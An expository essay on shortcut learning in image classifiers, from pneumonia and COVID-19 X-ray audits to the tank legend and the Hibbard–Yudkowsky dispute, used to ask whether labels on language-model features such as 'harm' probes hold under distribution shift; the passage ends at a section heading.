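# Shortcut learning as a precedent for internal features that match their labels only in-distribution

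## What a shortcut is and how it became an argument about machine values

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model answers its test data correctly by relying on a property of the input that tends to accompany the right answer. The model then makes mistakes on inputs where the property no longer accompanies that answer. The best-known cases are image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that relied on a metal token identifying the hospital, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) lists classifiers that relied on photographers' tags.

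A similar worry now applies to the internal activity of language models. Researchers label parts of this activity with words such as "harm" or "user" after looking at a limited number of examples. The classifier cases may help predict whether those labels will still fit when the inputs change.

### Stars, moons and four sets of rules

Developers don't write an image classifier's decision rule by hand. They collect pictures, have people label them, and randomly split them into a training set and a held-out test set. They adjust a neural network's numerical weights until its answers match the labels in the training set, then measure its accuracy on the test set. Because the split is random, both sets come from the same process, so the test measures accuracy in-distribution. The result can show that a network has only memorized its training pictures, but not which property of the pictures the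 network relies on.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network with three fully connected layers to tell stars from moons. In every training picture, a star appeared in the top right or bottom left corner, and a moon in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing on pictures where location no longer went with shape. It had learned to use the object's location rather than its shape. Chance performance is the expected result if stars and moons each appear equally often in all four corners, because a rule based on location is then right half the time.

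Location here is a cue, a property of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't what the label means. The rule based on location is the shortcut. The intended rule, which the people who made the labels had in mind, uses shape. Moving the objects to new corners is a distribution shift, a change in the process that produces the inputs. After the shift, combinations of shape and location that were rare or absent in training become common.

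The authors place shortcuts among four nested sets of decision rules, each contained in the one before:

1. All possible rules, most of them useless. "Answer star if the picture has a white pixel" fails even on the training pictures, because moons have white pixels too.
2. Rules that fit the training set. Some of these fit only by memorizing it and fail on held-out pictures.
3. Rules that also pass the held-out test. The toy example has at least three: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
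4. The intended rule, which also keeps working under distribution shift.

A shortcut is a rule that works on data from the training distribution but is not the intended rule. A held-out test from that distribution cannot distinguish the two, however large it is. A test on shifted data can reveal a shortcut, but only if the shift disturbs the cue that the shortcut uses. For example, randomizing object size would expose a network that classifies objects by counting pixels, but a network that relies on their location would still score perfectly.

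The training pictures favored neither location nor shape, so the network's construction determined which one it learned to use. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, could not have taken the location shortcut. Machine-learning researchers call a learner's built-in preference for some rules over others its inductive bias, and this bias determines which rule it learns when several fit the examples.

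"Intended" refers to a human purpose, and Steinmann and colleagues build this into a formal definition. For a given task, people consider some properties of the input relevant. A correlation between the target and any other property is spurious, even if it is perfect, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. In their running example, a classifier meant to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds relies on whether the background is water or land. If the developers had wanted to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and relying on the bird would be the shortcut. They also distinguish correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, from those created by data collection, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. This distinction matters for fixing shortcuts because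 careful sampling removes the signature correlation, but a representative sample will still show waterbirds near water more often than landbirds.

### How a feature inside a model gets its label

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A feature is one of those numbers, or a weighted combination of many of them (a "direction"), whose strength varies with the input. Here "feature" always means something inside the model, although work on shortcuts often uses the word for a property of the picture, such as location or shape. A feature label is the word or phrase that someone assigns to a feature. People commonly arrive at a label in one of two ways.

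The first is a probe. Researchers collect, say, a thousand messages and have people mark each one as harmful or harmless. They run the messages through the model, record the activations at some layer, and train a simple classifier to predict the human marks from those activations. The classifier is usually a weighted sum with a threshold, and its weights define a direction in activation space. They call that direction the model's "harm" feature, using a label they chose before they found the direction.

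A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller model that learns, without any labels, to rebuild each list of activations by combining a few parts from a large set. Each part is called an SAE latent. The labels come only afterwards, when a person or another language model reads the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and writes down what they seem to have in common.

Both routes rely on a finite sample, but they can go wrong at different steps. A probe is a classifier that takes activations instead of pixels as input, so the problem with the stars and moons applies to it directly. If every harmful message in the sample is also rude, a probe that detects rudeness will pass the held-out test. An SAE latent is not trained to predict the label "harm", so training doesn't push it toward a cue for harm. Instead, the reader generalizes from examples when choosing the label. A reader who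 sees twenty passages about violence may label the latent "harm" without knowing whether it also activates on a description of surgery or fails to activate on a polite attempt at fraud. The passages are also not a random sample, since the reader picked them for their high activation.

### How much a match on old data guarantees

A short calculation shows how far agreement on one distribution carries over to another. Suppose that the feature counts as "on" above some threshold and that for every input there is a right answer as to whether the label applies. Let *D* be the set of inputs on which feature and label disagree. Write *P*(*x*) for the probability of an input *x* under the original process and *Q*(*x*) for its probability under the new one. Let *e* be the probability of disagreement on the original data, which is *P*(*D*), and let *W* be the largest value that the ratio *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)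 takes for any input. Then, summing over the inputs in *D*:

*Q*(*D*) = Σ *Q*(*x*) = Σ *P*(*x*) · [*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)] ≤ *W* · Σ *P*(*x*) = *W* · *e*

So the disagreement rate under the shift is at most *W* times the rate before it. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) proves this inequality for a classifier and the true labels, and the same proof works with a feature in place of the classifier.

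If *e* = 1% and *W* = 50, the error rate on the new inputs is at most *W* times *e*, or 50%, which is no better than a coin toss for a label that applies to half of all inputs. The error rate can reach this maximum. Suppose that 1% of the original inputs are crime fiction, and that the feature gets all of these wrong and everything else right. If crime fiction becomes fifty times as common, it makes up half of the new inputs, and the feature is wrong on half of them. If a kind of text that the feature handles correctly becomes fifty times as common instead, the error rate may even fall.

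Keeping disagreement under 1% after such a shift requires an *e* of at most 0.02%, or one input in 5,000. Pagnoni and colleagues are optimistic because, as long as *W* is finite, a learner can reach the stricter target with a manageable increase in training examples. But people rarely measure *e* so finely for feature labels. If someone checks 100 random inputs and finds no disagreement, the true rate could still be 3%, because a feature that is wrong 3% of the time passes such a check about once in twenty tries (0.97 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.05). With *W* = 50, a rate of 3% gives a ceiling above 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. Establishing a rate of at most 0.02% with the same confidence takes about 15,000 checks with no disagreement.

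*W* has no upper limit if the new process yields inputs that the old one never did, such as a star in the top left corner, because the ratio then has a zero in the denominator. Even a perfect match on the old distribution, *e* = 0, then does not guarantee a match on the new one. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes an extreme example from earlier work by Ben-David and colleagues. Old and new inputs alternate along a line, and every old point has the label 0 and every new point the label 1. The rule "always answer 0" is right on every old point and wrong on every new one, although each new point lies right beside an old one.

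Losing the guarantee does not prove that the model will fail. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) gives conditions under which a model fitted only to the old data still does well on the new data, even when the ratio is unbounded. In its simulations, such a model could outperform models corrected for the shift. Much depends on how the ratio behaves in the tails, among rare inputs. The mathematics therefore does not settle whether a labeled feature will still match its label on new data, and only evidence about actual learners can reduce that uncertainty.

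The calculation also requires every new input to have a right answer fixed in advance. That assumption is harmless for tanks and waterbirds, but whether it holds for words like "happiness" was the main dispute when the shortcut problem first entered the debate about machine values.

### Smiles and tanks

In the column *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed making very intelligent machines safe by giving them learned values. He argued against written laws of the kind Isaac Asimov imagined for robots, because laws are always ambiguous. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more capable machines as a source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when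 they are not. He warned that a machine that maximized average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so he advised against reducing its values to one number.

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, circulated a draft book chapter that used this proposal as an example of technical failure. In it he asked whether such a machine would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. The two men argued about it on public mailing lists that June, and Yudkowsky later set out his side in an essay, *Magical Categories* (2008).

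The essay opens its argument with a story about the US Army in which researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classified all 100 photographs that the researchers had held back from training. The Pentagon ran its own tests and found the network no better than chance. In the researchers' photographs, the tanks had appeared on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky added that the story might or might not be true and that he had never found an original source.

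The tank story is probably not true. Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected dozens of versions and found no primary source for any of them. The versions contradict each other on nearly every detail, including whether the tanks were photographed in sunshine or under cloud, and whether the network relied on the length of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk on detecting tanks in pictures and had suggested from the audience that the network was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody is known to have confirmed this. A project from the early 1960s that may have been the subject of the talk processed its aerial photographs in a way that removed overall brightness.

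Branwen also argues that the legend exaggerates a real but modest problem. He cites a comparison by Torralba and Efros (2011) in which a classifier trained on cars from one image collection dropped from 57% to 36% when tested on cars from another. That is a loss of more than a third, whereas the classifier in the legend fails completely. The objection is fair, though limited, and it means that the evidence has to come from documented cases instead of the tank story.

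The essay's main argument is about counting and does not depend on the story. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures, and the number of ways to divide those into "yes" and "no" is 2 raised to that number. A set of labeled examples rules out every division that gets an example wrong. Among the divisions that remain, exactly half put any given unseen picture under "yes" and half under "no", so the examples alone never settle a new case. Yudkowsky concludes that supervised learning is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias, and that a machine's bias may differ from what its makers have in mind. However, the count gives every division equal weight, while real learners favor some over others. The argument proves that the right generalization has to come from something other than the examples, but how often real learners reach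 it is an empirical question.

Hibbard had objected to the draft at once, complaining in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006) that he had never proposed the sort of network in the tank story. He also argued that a machine capable of superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), a summary on his website, he called the scenario contradictory because it needs a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

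Yudkowsky first answered (2006) that the difficulty applies to supervised learning in general, and that even a network the size of a galaxy, trained on the same photographs, could just as well have learned to detect the weather. In a second message (2006), he separated two abilities that Hibbard's objection conflates. Telling two pictures apart is trivial because their pixels differ, but sorting them into the classes a person wants is a different problem because nothing in a picture marks its intended class. He illustrated this by reversing the tank story. If the researchers had wanted a weather detector, and the same photographs and labels had produced a tank detector, that network would have looked just as stupid, with as little justification.

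Hibbard also had a reply to this, which was stronger than his charge of contradiction. In his message of June 15, 2006, he wrote that people agree widely on how to classify things, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as they do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. By then he had also given up the hard-wired version. He thought the machine should keep learning to recognize human happiness, so that people's judgments would continue to correct it as the world changed.

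Continued correction answers part of the problem because it adds new inputs to the training data, which lowers *W*. Yudkowsky worried about timing. While a machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody can mark them as wrong, and once it can make them, the correction comes too late. That worry depends on a powerful machine acting on its classifications, but the underlying problem exists without one and is more serious for a feature that someone labels once and never checks again. The opposite view, that a capable model will reliably form human concepts, already appears in the comments under the 2008 essay, and many more people defend it now because of modern language models.

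### Two predictions

The essay groups two different claims together. One is that a learner may rely on a correlated cue, as the network in the legend relied on clouds. Everyone agrees on the right answer for the new cases here, since a tank in sunshine is still a tank. The known remedy, in principle, is to photograph tanks in all weathers or build a test set in which weather and tanks vary independently.

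The other claim is that the training examples may not determine where the concept's boundary lies. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a training set in which smiles are the positive examples and frowns, cats, a boat and a car are the negative ones. When the machine later encounters molecular smiley faces, it could count them as smiles or exclude them, and either choice would fit the training set. No cue has misled the learner, and it may classify every ordinary photograph of a face correctly, in any light and against any background. Excluding the molecular smiley faces requires a judgment about what people value, which nobody needed to make while labeling the photographs.

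Sometimes people have not yet made the judgment. The essay mentions Terri Schiavo, an American patient whose life support led to a public dispute. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off her life support was murder, because no one in ancient Greece was on life support and the considerations that divide people today did not affect the labels.

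In the terms of the bound, a learner that follows a cue gets a definite set *D* of inputs wrong, and the shift makes those inputs common. When the boundary is unsettled, the new inputs lie outside the old distribution, and in the Schiavo case *D* is undefined until people decide what the label means there. Testers can therefore expose a cue by recombining familiar elements, but to expose an unsettled boundary they need new kinds of input and people to judge them.

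The classifier cases are evidence for the first prediction and hardly bear on the second, since nobody disputes what a moon or a case of pneumonia is. Value words are exposed to both. Even for the first, a limited sample only permits a shortcut. Some inductive bias has to select it, and the bias that led an image classifier to a cue need not be at work in a language model that formed its features long before anyone thought of a label for them. With the galaxies and the smiley faces left out, the inference under test is this:

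1. Image classifiers that learned from limited samples have matched their labels on held-out data by relying on a cue, and have failed when the cue and the label came apart.
2. Features inside a model get their labels from similarly limited samples, through a probe or through someone's reading of the inputs that activate an SAE latent.
3. Therefore features that people have labeled with value-laden concepts will also match their labels in-distribution and fail under distribution shift.

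## Hospital scans, watermarks and backgrounds: audits of trained classifiers

Much of the evidence that image classifiers take shortcuts comes from audits. An auditor takes a classifier that scores well on held-out data and tries to find out what the score depends on. The auditor may test it on data from another source, map which parts of an image influence its output, or edit the image and see whether the output changes. Many of the most detailed audits concern chest X-rays, because several hospital systems have published large labeled collections of them.

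### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network that detects pneumonia at one hospital system also works at another. They gathered 158,323 chest radiographs from three American institutions: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. The images labeled as pneumonia made up 1.2% of the NIH set, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai set and 1.0% of the Indiana set.

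Part of that gap comes from differences between the patients. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. Another part comes from the labels, because the software that extracted them from Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted an image as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

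The researchers took a convolutional network already trained to classify everyday photographs and trained it further on images from NIH, Mount Sinai, or both. They set aside a fifth of the patients at those two systems for testing and used the Indiana images only as an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ranking.

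| Trained on | AUC on NIH | AUC on Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at a single system did significantly worse at the other. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana images show pneumonia, so a real loss there would be hard to detect. The network trained on both systems fell from 0.931 on the pooled test images to 0.815 in Indiana.

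That 0.931 is odd, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images when the researchers tested it on each set separately. Pooling the images lets a network raise its score by telling the two hospital systems apart, even though none of the images becomes easier to read.

### The score of a rule that reads only the hospital

Mount Sinai has 14,515 images with pneumonia and 27,881 without, and the NIH has 1,353 with and 110,767 without. A rule that answers "pneumonia" for every Mount Sinai image and "no pneumonia" for every NIH image would therefore correctly label about 91% of the images with pneumonia and 80% of those without, using no information about the patient.

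- True positive rate: 14,515 / (14,515 + 1,353) = 0.915
- False positive rate: 27,881 / (27,881 + 110,767) = 0.201
- AUC: 0.5 + (0.915 − 0.201)/2 = 0.857

The formula in the last line works for any rule that gives only two possible scores, if a tie between two images counts as half a win. Zech and colleagues ran a rule of this kind on their test images and got 0.861. The rule uses no information about the lungs, yet this result is higher than the trained network's score within either hospital system.

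The hospital can also explain why the pooled score exceeds both of its parts. Pick one image with pneumonia and one without, at random. By the same counts, the two come from different systems about 75% of the time, and in almost all of those pairs the image with pneumonia is the one from Mount Sinai. Suppose that a network ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ranked images from the same system only as well as the real network did in the separate tests. Its pooled AUC would be:

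0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929

0.731 is the share of pairs in which the pneumonia image came from Mount Sinai and the other image from the NIH. Both images came from Mount Sinai in a share of 0.184, and both came from the NIH in a share of 0.068. The real network scored 0.931.

The close match does not prove that the network ranked images this way. The network trained only on Mount Sinai radiographs could not have learned the contrast between the Mount Sinai and NIH systems, but it still reached 0.862 on the pooled images. By the same arithmetic, it ranked about 89% of the mixed pairs correctly, compared with 98% for the network trained on both. Sicker patients and the look of portable scans may account for much of that 89%.

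Zech and colleagues also tested whether an image reveals which hospital system it came from. They trained a separate network to identify the hospital system, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the frame to mark left and right. The published heatmaps come from this network, although retellings usually attribute the use of the token to the pneumonia detector. The network could also identify the hospital without the token. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

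Even a single hospital contained a cue of this kind. A network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient scans from its emergency department scans without error, and pneumonia was more common in the inpatient group (41.1%) than in the emergency group (32.8%). The researchers later found that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

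To test whether the pneumonia networks actually used this visible and predictive cue, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the sets differed in how the cases were divided between the systems. The hospital-only scores below are calculated by applying the formula above to each set's pneumonia rates, and the other scores are the researchers' measurements.

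| Pneumonia rate at each system | Hospital-only rule | Network on NIH and Mount Sinai | Network on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH 9.9%, Mount Sinai 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| NIH 9%, Mount Sinai 1% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% at both | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| NIH 1%, Mount Sinai 9% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| NIH 0.1%, Mount Sinai 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the researchers changed the cue and held the rest roughly constant. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks scored on data from the same two systems, but none of the gain carried over to Indiana. It is less certain that the skewed networks became worse in Indiana, because the 95% confidence intervals there overlap (0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and 0.552 to 0.730 for the one in the last row). In the main experiment,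 the network trained on both systems also had the highest Indiana score of the three. The study's firmest finding is that the cue inflated the in-distribution score, so 0.931 was a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, called the result "in some ways" a "trivial statistical point" but said it had held up in real experiments, according to *How well does imaging AI perform in the real world?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) explains this kind of shortcut statistically, as a calibration error in which a model has learned each group's disease rate and is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. On that view, raising the estimate for a Mount Sinai image is reasonable as long as the disease rates stay the same, but it becomes a mistake when the rates change or when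 a doctor wants to know what the lungs show.

### COVID-19 scans from separate sources

The pneumonia data contained both diagnoses at each hospital system, but early in the pandemic, developers of COVID-19 detectors often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such detectors to audit them in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positives were 408 radiographs other researchers had collected from journal figures and websites, and their negatives were the NIH images. The detectors did well on held-out images from those sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Training is partly random, so the team repeated it with small variations.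 They audited hundreds of models in all, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the answer, sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the left-right markers, arrows that journal authors had drawn on the images, the image edges, and the outlines of the heart and diaphragm. The team also trained a generative network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and the reverse. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it also frequently added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

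The researchers then edited the images directly to test whether a marker changes the detector's output, which neither method proves. They swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. The detector's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

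The researchers expected data from a single region to contain fewer shortcut cues, so they also trained detectors on the Valencian images, where positives and negatives came from the same region and the same research team had published both. These detectors did no better, scoring well on held-out Valencian images but poorly on the first dataset. The negatives had come from one hospital and the positives from several, at different times, and these differences apparently gave the detectors enough shortcut cues.

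The team also tested explanations for the losses other than shortcuts. Patients in journal figures might show more obvious disease than patients who had only tested positive, in which case the task itself would have changed. But the gap remained when the researchers counted Valencian images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, and it remained with simpler models.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues ran a second test, with different data and more precautions, in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). They avoided images from journal figures, used adult pneumonia cases as negatives, and cropped every image to a box around the lungs to remove letters and dates. A classifier trained on German COVID-19 images and NIH pneumonia images reached an AUC of 1.00 on held-out images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources.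 An AUC below 0.5 suggests that the classifier relied on some property that went with COVID-19 in the training sources but more often with pneumonia in the new ones. Cropping had not removed this property, which fits the earlier finding that the hospital can be identified from most regions of a radiograph.

A classifier trained only on Valencian images also had a large, though smaller, gap, scoring 0.96 on familiar sources and 0.63 on new ones. DeGrave and colleagues had found no benefit from regional data, so the two studies differ on whether it helps at all, but in neither did it solve the problem.

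Two of these studies provide direct evidence that probes can take shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues tried several simpler models, including a probe that used logistic regression on 1,024 activations from a network trained only on everyday photographs, whose weights they left fixed. The probe's performance on new hospitals fell at least as much as that of the fully trained detectors. Ben Ahmed and colleagues likewise kept almost all of a pretrained network fixed and trained a small classifier on top of it. However, a network trained on everyday photographs is unlikely to represent COVID-19, so the shortcut cue may have been the best signal available to the probe. A language model trained on a lot of text about harm may have more relevant features for a probe to use.

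### Horses, airplanes and camera traps

The photographer's tag on horse pictures is the best-known cue outside medicine. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector model, an older technique that summarizes the statistics of small image patches and passes the summary to a simple classifier. The other was a deep neural network first trained on a larger set. Both had excellent test accuracy.

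About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag in the lower left corner, which nobody had noticed. A heatmap method that divides a classifier's score among the pixels showed that the Fisher vector model relied mainly on the tag for these pictures, while the deep network relied on the horse and rider. Editing the pictures confirmed this. With the tag removed, the Fisher vector model no longer classified them as horses, while the deep network was hardly affected. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's classification from car to horse.

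The comparison shows that one learner can rely heavily on a cue that another, trained on the same data, almost ignores. Experiments with planted cues can reveal more about why training settles on one rule. Deep networks are also susceptible to such cues, and the one in this study relied on a different cue. It accepts only square pictures, so software had filled in the borders of the others. This padding was mostly plain blue around airplanes, and the network used it to recognize them. Changing how the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's answers. Auditors have since found a watermark cue in many later models trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection.

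The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without spotting the padding. They found it only after a program grouped thousands of heatmaps by similarity, which made an unusual strategy stand out as a cluster. The same program sorted the Fisher vector model's horse pictures into four groups. The model relied on the tag in two of them, on the horse and rider in another, and on hurdles and other riding equipment in the fourth. Someone who checked a few horse pictures could therefore easily have seen only ones where the model didn't use the tag. Anyone who labels a feature after reading a few of its top examples runs a similar risk.

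Natural backgrounds are harder to remove from a picture than a tag. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used pictures from twenty camera traps, which are cameras triggered by heat or motion. Each camera stays in one place, so its pictures share a background, and a network can learn which animals go with which background. The researchers trained systems on a handful of locations and tested them on others. Performance at new locations was poor, and it was worse for systems that had to name the animal than for those that only had to find it.

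Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region. They attribute this to species the classifier has never seen as well as to changed backgrounds. A classifier with no category for an animal will misname it whatever rule it uses. In their remedy, a general animal detector first locates the animal, and a classifier trained on a smaller set of local pictures then names it.

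Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a biased classifier that confused huskies with wolves because of snow. They wanted to see whether their new method for explaining individual predictions would help people recognize that they shouldn't trust the classifier. People often list this example alongside these cases, but because the bias was deliberate, it shows only that a classifier can rely on snow, not how often classifiers do so by accident.

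### How often performance falls at a new site

The other cases are also weak evidence of how often classifiers learn shortcuts, for a related reason. Researchers audit classifiers they suspect, and a dramatic failure makes a better paper than an uneventful check. A fairer estimate needs a set of classifiers that weren't chosen for their failures.

For *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) searched for every peer-reviewed study from January 2015 to April 2021 that tested a deep-learning diagnosis system on both internal and external images. They found 83 studies with 86 algorithms. Performance fell on external data for 70 of the 86 algorithms (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 42 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports that performance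 changed by less than 0.05 in either direction for 46.5% of the algorithms and improved by 0.05 or more for 4.6%.

New sites do tend to lower performance. Some of the 81% probably scored lower by chance, but chance should produce large gains about as often as large losses, and here the losses of 0.05 or more outnumber the gains by about ten to one. For most of these algorithms, the loss was small or moderate, much smaller than the fall from 1.00 to 0.38.

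The sample has its own selection problem. According to Gao, in *Exploring Model Generalizability*, the reviewers examined 6,018 papers, and only 1.4% had used external data. Nobody knows how the other systems would have performed on such data. Yu and colleagues list publication bias among the limits of their review and warn that a higher external score may come from leaked data or an unrepresentative test set. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, from 2026, reports that only 18.8% of its studies had used external data, and raises the possibility that teams with stronger methods are more willing to do so. If so, the published drops in performance understate the usual drop, whereas the audits of suspected shortcuts overstate it.

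Newer reviews suggest smaller losses but are based on less evidence. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found only six eligible studies from 2022 to mid-2025, all using CT or MRI scans, with a median fall in AUC of about 0.03. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a 2026 review of work on an eye cancer, includes a model whose AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 at a new clinic. Results outside radiology vary just as widely. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026), one classifier of brain-wave recordings kept its accuracy of more than 99% on outside data, while a voice classifier's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78.

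These reviews count drops in performance but don't establish their causes. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic that predicted the size of the drop. In the review by Suleman and colleagues, the largest loss came from a system for detecting neck fractures. Its specificity, the share of people without a fracture whom it correctly cleared, fell from 94% to 70% when researchers tested it on a group of older trauma patients. Older spines look different, so even a system that used only bone could do worse on them. Different scanners, different labeling standards and harder cases can also lower a score without any shortcut. So the 24% with substantial losses indicates how often a good internal score is seriously misleading for any reason, not how many algorithms took a shortcut.

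### What an audit can establish

A classifier can score well at a new hospital and still rely on a shortcut, because the cue may be present there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals almost as well as at familiar ones. A shortcut based on either could pass an external test. Ben Ahmed and colleagues saw hints of such a shortcut when a classifier trained on Spanish COVID-19 images recognized 88% of cases from Arkansas, while one trained on German images recognized 68%. Zech and colleagues describe a cue that could work at almost any hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many images of collapsed lungs show a tube, and a network could score well by detecting it. But that network would miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

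Heatmaps narrow the search, but a person still has to recognize what they highlight. When Ben Ahmed and colleagues retrained their classifier with a few images from new sources, its accuracy on those sources improved, but they could not tell from the heatmaps whether it had stopped using shortcuts. Some cues are invisible to people. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, note that networks can detect sex and race in brain scans, although clinicians generally cannot. Their method does not require anyone to recognize the cue. It compares how strongly each image region influences the output of three networks: the one under audit, one trained to predict the patient's sex, and one trained on balanced data. If the regions rank in much the same order for the audited network as for the sex predictor, the audited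 network may be relying on sex, though the researchers acknowledge that this result is a correlation.

Editing the input gives the best evidence, because it changes the suspected cue and leaves the rest of the image nearly intact. The marker swaps and the tag on the Ferrari are examples. *RoentMod* (2025) extends the approach to cues that can't be cut out or pasted in, using a generative model to make realistic changes to chest X-rays. Its results suggest that leading systems for diagnosing several conditions at once may still use shortcuts. Researchers can test a labeled feature the same way, by changing only the suspected cue in a passage, keeping the meaning fixed, and checking whether the activation changes.

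All of these methods relate the classifier's output to something in its input. An edit can show that the answer depended on the tag, but not what the network represented internally. Pasting a tag onto a Ferrari could produce the same wrong answer from a network that contains nothing to distinguish a horse from a car and from one that represents the horse perfectly well but gives the tag more weight in the final step. Achara and colleagues cite studies of medical networks that often encoded a patient's age or sex without that information driving unfair predictions, which also suggests that what a network represents can't be inferred from its outputs alone. This matters for a feature label because the label describes something inside the network, and a network with a faulty output may still contain a feature that deserves the name "horse".

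## Why training settles on a cue: theory and planted-cue experiments

In some tasks, a cue adds information. Pneumonia is hard to see on a radiograph, so a rule that also uses the hospital's disease rate can make fewer mistakes than one that uses only the lungs. In pictures of cows, however, the animal's shape is enough to label every picture correctly, while a grassy background goes with the label "cow" in perhaps 95% of them. A rule based on shape is already perfect on the training data, so adding the background can't make it more accurate. Networks trained on pictures like these often rely on the background even so, and the audits don't explain why.

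In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why training settles on a cue, using tasks they had made as easy as possible. The intended property always gives the right label, a linear boundary separates the classes, and the cue takes only two values. They proved that ordinary training can still produce a classifier that relies on the cue, through either the geometry of the examples (geometric skew) or their relative numbers (statistical skew).

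### Geometric skew

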